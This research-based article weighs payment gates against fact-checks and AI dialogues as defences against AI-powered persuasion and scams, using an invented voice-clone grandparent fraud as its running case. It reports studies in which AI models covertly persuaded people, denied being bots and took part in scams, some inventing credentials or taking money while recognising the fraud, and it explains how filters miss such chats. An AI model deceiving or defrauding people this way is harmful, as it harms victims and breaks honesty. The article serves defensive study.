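# Gating harmful actions versus correcting false beliefs as defences against AI persuasion

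## The path from a false message to a harmful act

Deception causes harm in two steps. A person comes to believe something false, then acts on it, for example by sending money to a thief or reposting a rumour. Defenders can work on either step. Belief correction is any defence that tries to make a person's belief more accurate, such as a fact-check, a label on a post, a lesson about manipulation techniques or a warning about whoever is doing the persuading. An action gate is any defence that adds a check, a delay or a block between a decision and its harmful effect, whatever the person believes. Examples include a bank holding a suspicious transfer and a social network making users confirm before they share. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made convincing lies easy to produce, which may strain one kind of defence more than the other.

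### An invented scam

This invented case follows the pattern in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, an advice page from the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud.

Doreen is 79 and lives alone in Leeds. At 10:05 on a Tuesday her phone rings and she hears what sounds like her grandson Callum, crying. He says he has hit another car while on holiday in Florida and is in jail, and he begs her not to tell his mum. Then a calmer man comes on, says he is Callum's lawyer, and tells her the court wants £6,000 bail by noon. He reads out the details of a UK account. At 10:40 Doreen opens her banking app, adds the account as a new payee and sends the money. By 11:15 the thieves have moved it through two more accounts and into cryptocurrency. Callum really is in Florida, where it is early morning, and he is asleep in his hotel with his phone on silent.

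### Where someone could have stepped in

The scammers needed to clone Callum's voice before they could ring anyone. The survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) reports that less than 30 seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice, and Callum's holiday videos run to several minutes. The developer of the AI cloning software could have refused the request. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) lists six stages at which a fraudster might want an AI's help: planning, researching targets, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. But a developer sees only the requests that reach its own product, and a filmmaker might also want a tearful script in a young man's voice. To refuse the right customers, the developer has to know what the recording is for, or whether the owner of the voice agreed to it.

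Phone companies and social platforms could also block the contact if they know that a number or account belongs to a fraudster. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 66% of scams in which the victim sent the money started online and 17% started through telecoms. By value, the shares are 32% and 28%. The figures are based on what victims told their banks, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants technology firms to share the cost.

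By 10:10 Doreen believes the story, and her family are best placed to correct her. The FTC tells people to hang up and ring the relative on a known number, to ask something only the real person could answer, and to tell someone else in the family even if the caller demanded secrecy. Ringing Callum would have failed, but ringing his mother would probably have worked. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, one participant said her family agreed on code words after fake emergency calls with AI-generated voices targeted older people she knew. Doreen could have used a code word to test the caller without knowing anything about Florida.

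Software that listens to the call might warn her too. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) took participants through a simulated phone scam of 40 utterances in five stages, gave AI alerts to two of the three groups, and asked whether they believed each utterance was part of a scam. Such a system has to recognise fraud from the conversation alone, which is easier when the fraud builds slowly. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a test set for phone-scam forecasting, includes a call in which a fake customer-service agent offers a coupon, then an app, then asks for a small payment. One forecasting score rose from 0.30 at the greeting to 0.99 before any mention of money. In a more abrupt call, like Doreen's, the caller opened with the news that the victim's son was in trouble abroad, and the same score was 0.00 at that point.

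Between 10:10 and 10:40 she has decided to pay but has not yet paid. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides AI-assisted fraud into eight stages, from reconnaissance to moving the proceeds. The tactic that matters most in this half hour is "decision compression", Ashraf's term for reducing the time and channels a victim has for checking. The noon deadline limits her time, and "don't tell mum" removes a channel. Ashraf cites a pooled estimate that people spot deepfakes only about 55.5% of the time, and concludes that defenders should protect the decision instead of training people to detect fakes. The model is one author's proposal and its hypotheses have not yet been tested, but the FTC's account of real calls describes both urgency and secrecy.

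A bank clerk can step in at this point. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, branch staff who notice signs of a scam call the police. UK Finance counts 12,034 such calls in 2025 and £58.8 million saved. But Doreen used her phone, as most victims now do, and only about 1% of the year's fraudulent payments of this type went through a branch.

Her bank gets its first solid clue when she types in the account number. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a paper on chatbots that waste scammers' time and extract their account details, models a scam as trust-building, then escalation, then a request, and only then disclosure of the receiving account. The bank therefore has minutes, or seconds, to weigh a new payee, a large sum and perhaps a name that does not match the account.

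After 10:40, the only remaining defence is to act quickly. The sending bank can alert the receiving bank, which may still freeze the money. AARP, the US organisation for older people, advises victims of grandparent scams to contact their bank immediately in case it can stop or reverse the transfer. Once the money has been converted into cryptocurrency, recovery is unlikely. A refund from the bank would cover Doreen's loss, but the thieves would still have the £6,000.

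### What the defender has to know

To tell Doreen that her belief is false, someone has to know that Callum is not in jail, which his mother could find out but Doreen's bank could not. General facts, such as AARP's point that police never collect bail from relatives, help a little, but a frightened grandmother has to remember them while a man who says he is a lawyer is talking.

A gate can work with much less evidence than a correction needs. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a UK bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud by someone other than the payer before it can delay a customer's payment. The regulator explains that this means more than speculation and requires an objective factual basis, but not actual knowledge. The bank does not have to establish where Callum is. Similarly, a platform can ask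 every user to pause before sharing a link they have not opened, without having to work out whether a rumour is true, as a fact-checker must.

The lower standard leads to mistakes. The Financial Conduct Authority warns that an unusual payment may not be suspicious, since many people spend erratically for good reasons. For example, a grandmother who really is paying a lawyer's bill looks much like Doreen.

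Another advantage of the gate is that better fakes do not directly weaken the signal it uses, because a £6,000 payment to a new account looks the same to the bank whether the cloned voice was flawless or poor. However, the scammer can coach the victim in advance on how to answer the bank's questions and tell her to ignore its warnings. If the bank relies on what Doreen tells it, the gate's success again depends on how much influence the scammer has over her.

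### Gates that ask and gates that stop

Some gates leave the choice with the user. A confirmation step is a screen or question that the user must answer before the act goes through, and the user can still choose to continue. Other gates override the user, as when a bank refuses a payment or holds it while staff investigate.

Many defences combine gating with correction. A bank's warning screen appears at the point of action, but if Doreen can click through it, it protects her only by changing her mind or her mood. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written by the consultancy Axiom Economics for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, says warnings should make the payer reconsider whether the story is plausible, and slow the payment enough for that to happen. The consultants also note that timing is a difficulty, because people at the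 payment stage may already have committed themselves and want to get it over with. Chatbot designers use friction for similar reasons. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews earlier work on "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt automatic behaviour and make room for reflection.

Even holding a payment is partly an attempt to correct the payer's false belief. When the UK Treasury published the draft law allowing banks to delay payments, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, it said they needed the extra time to contact the customer or relevant third parties. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister's hope that banks would "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that simply refusing a payment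 may achieve little when the payer trusts the fraudster, because the payer can go to another bank. The regulator's final text confirms that the rules do not prevent a bank from trying to talk the customer out of paying by another route.

A practical way to sort these cases is by what happens if the victim still believes the false message. With a warning screen, the payment goes through. A hold delays the payment until the hold ends. A refusal stops that payment, but Doreen could still lose the money if she can make another.

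### Authorised push payment fraud

Doreen's loss is an example of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives victims into sending the money themselves. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for instance with a stolen card. Passwords and passcodes are meant to keep out people other than the customer, so they don't stop APP fraud, where the customer makes the payment.

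The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes the fraudster as someone "pretending to be a genuine payee". UK Finance also counts payments whose purpose is fraudulent, and under this broader definition its members recorded losses of £576.4 million in 248,070 cases in 2025.

UK Finance divides these cases into two types, and the type affects which gates can work. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes to a criminal, as when a fake email from a solicitor gives new bank details. A check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account can catch this. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes to the intended payee, such as a seller who never ships or an investment manager with no fund, so a name check can't catch it. UK Finance says people who trust the payee are likely to pay regardless of warnings. Redirection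 made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. The banks attribute part of that fall to their own warnings and campaigns, but they have not tested this explanation.

Doreen's case is closer to redirection. The account is probably not in a lawyer's name, so a name check might alert her, unless the caller has told her to expect a mismatch.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

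Defences that act on the conversation need a way to tell bad persuasion from good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate without deceiving, by playing on real guilt or fear.

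*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds the test that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Doreen's case shows why that test also needs the clause about misrepresentation. Recognising a grandson by his voice is a sensible inference that would have served her well for most of her life, but this time the evidence was forged.

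El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy, even if they lose nothing. Honest argument can still lead to harm, as when someone persuades you to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows the child is allergic to it. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame the client in the same session. An AI developer trying to stop its model from manipulating people has to draw that line, but a bank deciding whether to hold a £6,000 payment does not, because it is guarding against the outcome. The distinction does apply to the bank's own messages, because a warning that only frightens customers, without giving them a reason to doubt the payee, manipulates them as the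 scammer does.

### Four questions for judging a defence

The *SCRIPTMIND* experiment asked people whether a call was a scam. This measures belief but does not show whether people would act differently, because a person can have doubts and still pay. Measuring behaviour can produce results that designers do not expect. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment on manipulative chatbots, a simple warning at the right moment changed what users did. When users also had to write a reply, the researchers detected no benefit over giving no warning.

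The Payment Systems Regulator's consultants raise the risk that people will learn to click past repeated warnings. Stopping one payment also may not end the fraud, since victims of romance scams in the UK Finance data made an average of 9.7 payments each.

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate gate on payments stops mostly honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and that a gate catches 80% of those while wrongly stopping 0.1% of the rest. It stops 80 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments, or more than twelve false positives for every fraud. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the gate stops a payment. An extra question takes a few seconds, but a hold of several days could make someone lose a house they are trying to buy.

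Ashraf predicts that as more organisations verify requests by calling back, attackers will answer those calls with cloned voices. Attackers may also move the money by a less guarded route, which is called displacement. The consumer group Which? has highlighted a sharp rise in scam transfers that the UK's mandatory refund scheme does not cover. In the UK Finance figures, fraudulent payments between accounts at the same bank rose from 4,868 in 2024 to 17,959 in 2025, and international ones from 5,983 to 12,312. Displacement would produce such increases, but the counts alone are not enough to tell why the fraudsters moved.

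## What AI persuasion does to beliefs and to actions

Correcting a false belief protects people only if the belief leads them to act. Most experiments on AI persuasion could not test this because they measured only what participants thought after talking to a chatbot, as did the best-known work on using AI to correct conspiracy beliefs. Three recent studies also recorded what people did.

### Signing a real petition

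*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants first rated a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, and the organisation behind it. Some then chatted by text for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

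Afterwards everyone could sign the petition on a separate website. The researchers counted only people who entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked a final button. In September 2025 the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points (pp) compared with the other group. In March 2026, with new prompts and some newer models, the increase was 19.7 pp.

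The effects on giving were smaller. Participants in the 2025 experiment could donate any part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation, and the persuasive conversation added 8p to the average gift. Participants in the 2026 experiment could direct 25p of the researchers' money to a charity, and the share who chose the petition's sponsor rose by 6.1 percentage points.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

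Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt. Across those versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero with so few data points.

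The difference between effects on attitudes and on signing is clearest for factual information. In 2025, prompting the model to give evidence about the issue itself raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 pp. In 2026, the factual approach was the best of the eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 pp. Signing rose by 21.2 pp when the model got people to plan when, where and how they would sign, by 20.6 pp when it led them through a series of growing commitments, and by 23.7 pp when it could mix all the strategies. In both experiments, the versions that participants said they learned most from changed attitudes most but produced no more signatures than the others.

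A plausible explanation is that the conversations affected supporters of the petition differently from everyone else. Attitudes moved mainly among participants who had not supported it, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Someone who already worries about child poverty doesn't need to hear why it is bad, and signs because somebody asked them to and walked them through it. This breakdown was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the smaller attitude change among supporters wasn't just due to their having no room left at the top of the rating scale.

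The correlations are weak evidence on their own. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05, which comes from 15 points, and −0.60 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.18, which comes from eight. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. But the same few conditions were enough to reveal a correlation of more than 0.8 between learning and attitude change, so an equally strong link between attitudes and signing would probably have shown up.

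These correlations also compare group averages, so they do not rule out that participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign than those who didn't.

### Applying this to defences

Neither experiment tested a defence, so any implications for defences are inferred. If the conversations that are best at changing attitudes are not the best at changing behaviour, the same could be true of corrections. A fact-check might substantially lower belief in a rumour but barely change the number of people who share it. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars and sustainable behaviour, similarly draws on earlier research in treating effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour as not interchangeable. This strengthens the case for counting shares or payments in trials of labels and warnings.

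People who already agree with a persuader are particularly hard to protect by correcting false beliefs. If a fake charity collects money for hungry children, its donors are right that the children are hungry and that money would help. They are wrong only about who is collecting it, so a correction about anything else would not protect them.

Scammers also use some of the techniques that raised signing. The man who rang Doreen told her how much to send, where to send it and by when. This is close to the planning strategy, which raised signing by 21.2 percentage points.

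Unlike signing a petition, Doreen's payment depended on a false belief. When an act depends on a single false claim, correcting the claim should usually prevent the act, if the correction arrives in time and the victim trusts it over the scammer. Signing a petition is also a much smaller commitment than sending £6,000, and the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a fraudster has to win.

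### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Even if AI can move people to act, it might add little to what human persuaders already do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Three experiments measured agreement with UK policy positions on a 100-point scale.

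AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 percentage points and the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. The researchers also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

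The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

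Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant felt the partner had lied. Defences that rely on people spotting falsehoods as they read may therefore work poorly. An AI developer could instead limit how much and how quickly its chatbot writes. However, the slowed-down AI was tested only on attitudes, and in the petition experiments, adding more facts did little to increase signing.

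The fourth experiment compared 18 fundraisers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at persuading participants to give Save the Children some of a real £1 bonus. The fundraisers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who did. Its instructions were to explain what a donation achieves in practice, which is different from using facts to argue that the cause matters.

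That is a big difference, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is an easy decision. The contest was also entirely in text between strangers, with copying and pasting disabled. A doorstep fundraiser or a friend might do better.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to their participants. Among those who answered again, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about £1. This decay matters a good deal to a political campaign but hardly at all to a scammer, who may need the victim to stay convinced for only an hour. The researchers measured nothing between the end of the conversation and several months later, so they cannot say how much persuasion would wear off during a cooling-off period (a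 fixed wait before an act takes effect) of a day or two.

### A romance scam without the theft

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closer to real fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build affection or friendship over weeks of messages and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, mostly low-level workers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

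All 34 insiders who gave interviews from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

The researchers then ran a trial of the trust-building stage. Volunteers chatted with two partners over WhatsApp for a week, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scam tactics, and the other was an AI agent that delayed its replies, made typing errors and restarted the chat after long silences. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers to install it, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust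 in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

Only 22 people finished the trial, so those percentages amount to about ten people obeying the AI and four obeying the human. Whether chance could explain the difference depends on how many people obeyed both. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and 0.18 if nobody obeyed both. Only the first is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

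The trial has other limitations. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The university employees had far less practice than people who run these scams every day, and no one in the trial risked any money. The headline of Gaetano (2026), *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, on the trade site Accounting Today, gave the advantage as "2.5x" and left out these limitations. The trial better supports the more modest claim that an AI can pass as a new friend for a week among people who do not expect an AI, and that some of them will then do as it asks.

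Gressel and colleagues also tested some simple ways to detect the AI. They asked three commercial models playing the friend five questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and the models never identified themselves as AI. Commercial content filters also failed on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but every flag was for an innocent message. Until someone asks for money, these conversations are friendly chat, without the threats or abuse that such filters are designed to detect.

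### Getting people to listen

The participants in all of these experiments had already agreed to take part in the conversations. Even the romance-baiting volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Sceptics argue that in the real world the hard part is getting people into the conversation at all.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. The adverts reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that winning over a voter this way could still cost less than with ordinary campaign adverts, but that a campaign would struggle to do it on a large scale. They would expect about 57,000 extra votes if 130 million American adults saw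 the advert.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that differences in reach generally outweigh differences in persuasiveness. A message's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If one message changes the minds of 4% of the 1,000 people it reaches, and another changes the minds of 1% of 100,000, the first changes 40 minds and the second changes 1,000. Tappin raises this objection despite having worked on the petition experiments and the comparison with expert persuaders, which measured large effects of AI.

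The argument is weaker for fraud than for politics, because a political chatbot has to wait for people to opt in, while a scammer rings or texts them. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports findings by the non-profit Consumer Reports that most people have already encountered one. Few people engage even so, and the insiders in the romance-baiting study described messaging huge numbers of people and quickly dropping the unpromising ones. But a scammer can profit from a success rate of one in a thousand conversations, which would achieve little for a political campaign. Taking £6,000 from that one person is a good return if the other 999 conversations cost almost nothing.

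### What AI-run scams cost and earn

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which a buyer pays a $70 delivery fee for free furniture that never arrives. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so this rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay.

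All 1,200 conversations together cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, so one $70 fee would pay for more than 4,600 of them. This excludes the cost of fake accounts and of moving the stolen money. The conversations were also short, and buyers who paid typically gave in by the third exchange. A romance scam takes weeks of messages, which may partly explain why the insiders still found human labour cheaper.

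AI developers did not reliably prevent the scam. xAI's Grok refused every time, but eight of the ten models took part in almost every conversation. In 133 conversations, the seller model identified its own behaviour as a possible scam but still took the money.

Buyers who tried to check the seller's identity had mixed results. Squire made some simulated buyers guarded, meaning they would pay only if the seller seemed to be a real, findable person. The Chinese model Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and got the money in all 16. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the guarded buyer pay on delivery in 85 of 90 conversations. Payment on delivery works as an action gate, because a buyer who believes every word still loses nothing if the furniture doesn't come. Paying half in advance is a weaker gate, and buyers who were merely cautious usually accepted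 it and lost $35.

To work out what such scams earn from real people, we would need to know how many people the AI approached, how many paid and how much they lost. Published figures tend to cover only the losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, but that includes scams of every kind. *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) reports that AI-related scams cost US consumers close to $1 billion. Neither total shows how many attempts were made, or whether the AI held the conversation or just helped a person write it.

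AI's contribution is also hard to measure from the messages themselves. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams based on Reddit data, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the target to reply. ChatGPT was spreading at the time, but the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones or measure how much AI had contributed. They also found that more than 95% of the scams were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure, and they expect automated detection to remain difficult as scammers use AI to vary the wording.

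## Correcting a false belief after it has formed

Debunking means correcting a specific false claim after someone has encountered it. By then the person may have repeated it or acted on it, so a debunker has to be quick as well as convincing. The main tools are written fact-checks, labels or notes on social media posts, and conversations with an AI model.

### Written fact-checks

A professional fact-checker picks a public claim, looks for evidence and publishes an article with a verdict. This often takes many hours or even days, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024). Most of these articles appear on fact-checkers' own websites, and a 2017 study found that more than half of American adults had never visited one. Half of American adults think fact-checkers are biased.

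People who read a fact-check usually end up with more accurate beliefs. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 US election. When they went back to the same participants later, the improvement had faded but not disappeared. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, find reliable but typically modest effects for conspiracy theories and related misinformation. *Just the Facts* (2026) adds that these effects often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

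People go on reasoning from a claim even after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a correction has to replace the false explanation with another. For example, a reader who learns that a warehouse fire was not arson may keep suspecting arson until someone explains what started it.

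Fact-checkers only investigate public claims. Nobody was going to publish an article about whether Callum was in jail.

### Labels on posts

A platform can attach a fact-checker's verdict to a post, so people see the correction and the claim together. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment in which such warnings lowered the average accuracy rating of fake news from 3.31 to about 2.3. The drop was almost the same whether the fact-checker shared the participant's politics or opposed them, and ratings of real news did not change significantly.

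Data from real platforms are harder to interpret. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*, the MIT researcher David Rand described Facebook posts that spread rapidly until the company identified them as misinformation, when engagement "completely ends". A label alone is unlikely to have ended engagement. Facebook may also have shown the posts to fewer people or removed them, and either would be an action gate. Rand concluded that platforms should identify false posts faster and cover more of them.

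### Community Notes

On X, volunteers fact-check posts by writing short notes on those they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and that Meta has ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Notes therefore work mainly by changing what readers do.

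Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of notes using 6,757 posts that received them between March and June 2023. They compared each post with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts that never received a note but had gathered reposts, likes, replies and views at a similar rate before the note appeared. After the note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than their controls.

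Chuai and colleagues used a different method on posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 62.0%. The two studies roughly agree for the months they share. Chuai's team also found that notes became more effective over time, cutting reposts by about 25% in the programme's first month and 70% by the end of the period. This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies' overall estimates.

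Over a post's whole life the reduction is much smaller, at 11.6% of reposts and 5.5% of views, because most of the spread happens before the note appears. Based on Slaughter's averages, roughly 75% of reposts and 59% of views came before the note. For reposts, the average post would have had 2,234 without a note, counting up to 48 hours after the time its note appeared. The note prevented 259 of them, which was 46.1% of the reposts still to come. About 562 were therefore still to come, and the other 1,672 had already happened.

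Faster notes prevented far more. This table gives the results from Slaughter and colleagues by how long the note took:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts in the slowest group also gained more views than their controls after the note appeared, perhaps because the note drew attention to posts people had forgotten.

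Few Community Notes on X appear early enough to limit much of a post's spread. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, posts with notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours on average, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. A later analysis, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), found a median of 15.3 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that people took a median of 10.4 hours to write a note and volunteers took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Of the displayed notes studied in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% later disappeared, and notes about politics and health were especially likely to do so.

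Individual users post corrections sooner than Community Notes contributors do. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), more than 99% of misleading posts received a correcting reply before anyone had written the first note. However, people have to open the replies to see the correction, and then decide which replies to trust.

AI has made notes quicker to write. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, and the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the AI writer proposed its note first 60% of the time.

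Humans still do the rating, and this now limits the system. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Miller's team tries to save raters' time by deleting notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The estimates of how much notes reduce reposts predate the AI writers, so the share of a post's spread that happens before a note appears may now be lower than 75%.

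### Conversations with an AI

A fact-check or note gives everyone the same correction, but two people may believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could respond to each person's own reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read their answers and tried to talk them out of the theory in three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

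Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% of its starting level. In the first experiment, everyone started above the midpoint of the scale, and 27.4% of the treated participants ended up below it. The researchers detected no fading of the effect after ten days or two months. The effect was weaker, at about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview.

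Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on policy attitudes had mostly disappeared after five to ten months. That is much longer than two months, so the results are compatible.

The evidence in the AI's messages seems to be the main reason these conversations reduce false beliefs. *Just the Facts* tested variations on the conversation, and the effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence or arguments. The evidence was also good. Rand told Hendrix that a professional fact-checker had rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

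Those theories were mostly old and well documented. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same approach 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 6 to 8 days after the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. They also reduced belief more than a static list of the known facts, which is close to a written fact-check. The difference was 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 points after Kirk's death.

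Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI argued less from facts and more often urged caution about drawing conclusions. That is mildly encouraging for defending against scams, because a chatbot could not know where Callum was but could point out that nothing so far proved he was in jail. But a shift of 7 points out of 100 would probably not have stopped Doreen, and no one in these experiments was on the phone with a scammer.

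A chatbot replies in seconds, so the delay in correcting a false belief depends almost entirely on when the believer starts the conversation. The researchers recruited people for these conversations, but someone who is sure of a false belief has little reason to open a chatbot and ask to be corrected.

### AI that argues for the conspiracy

The same technique can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

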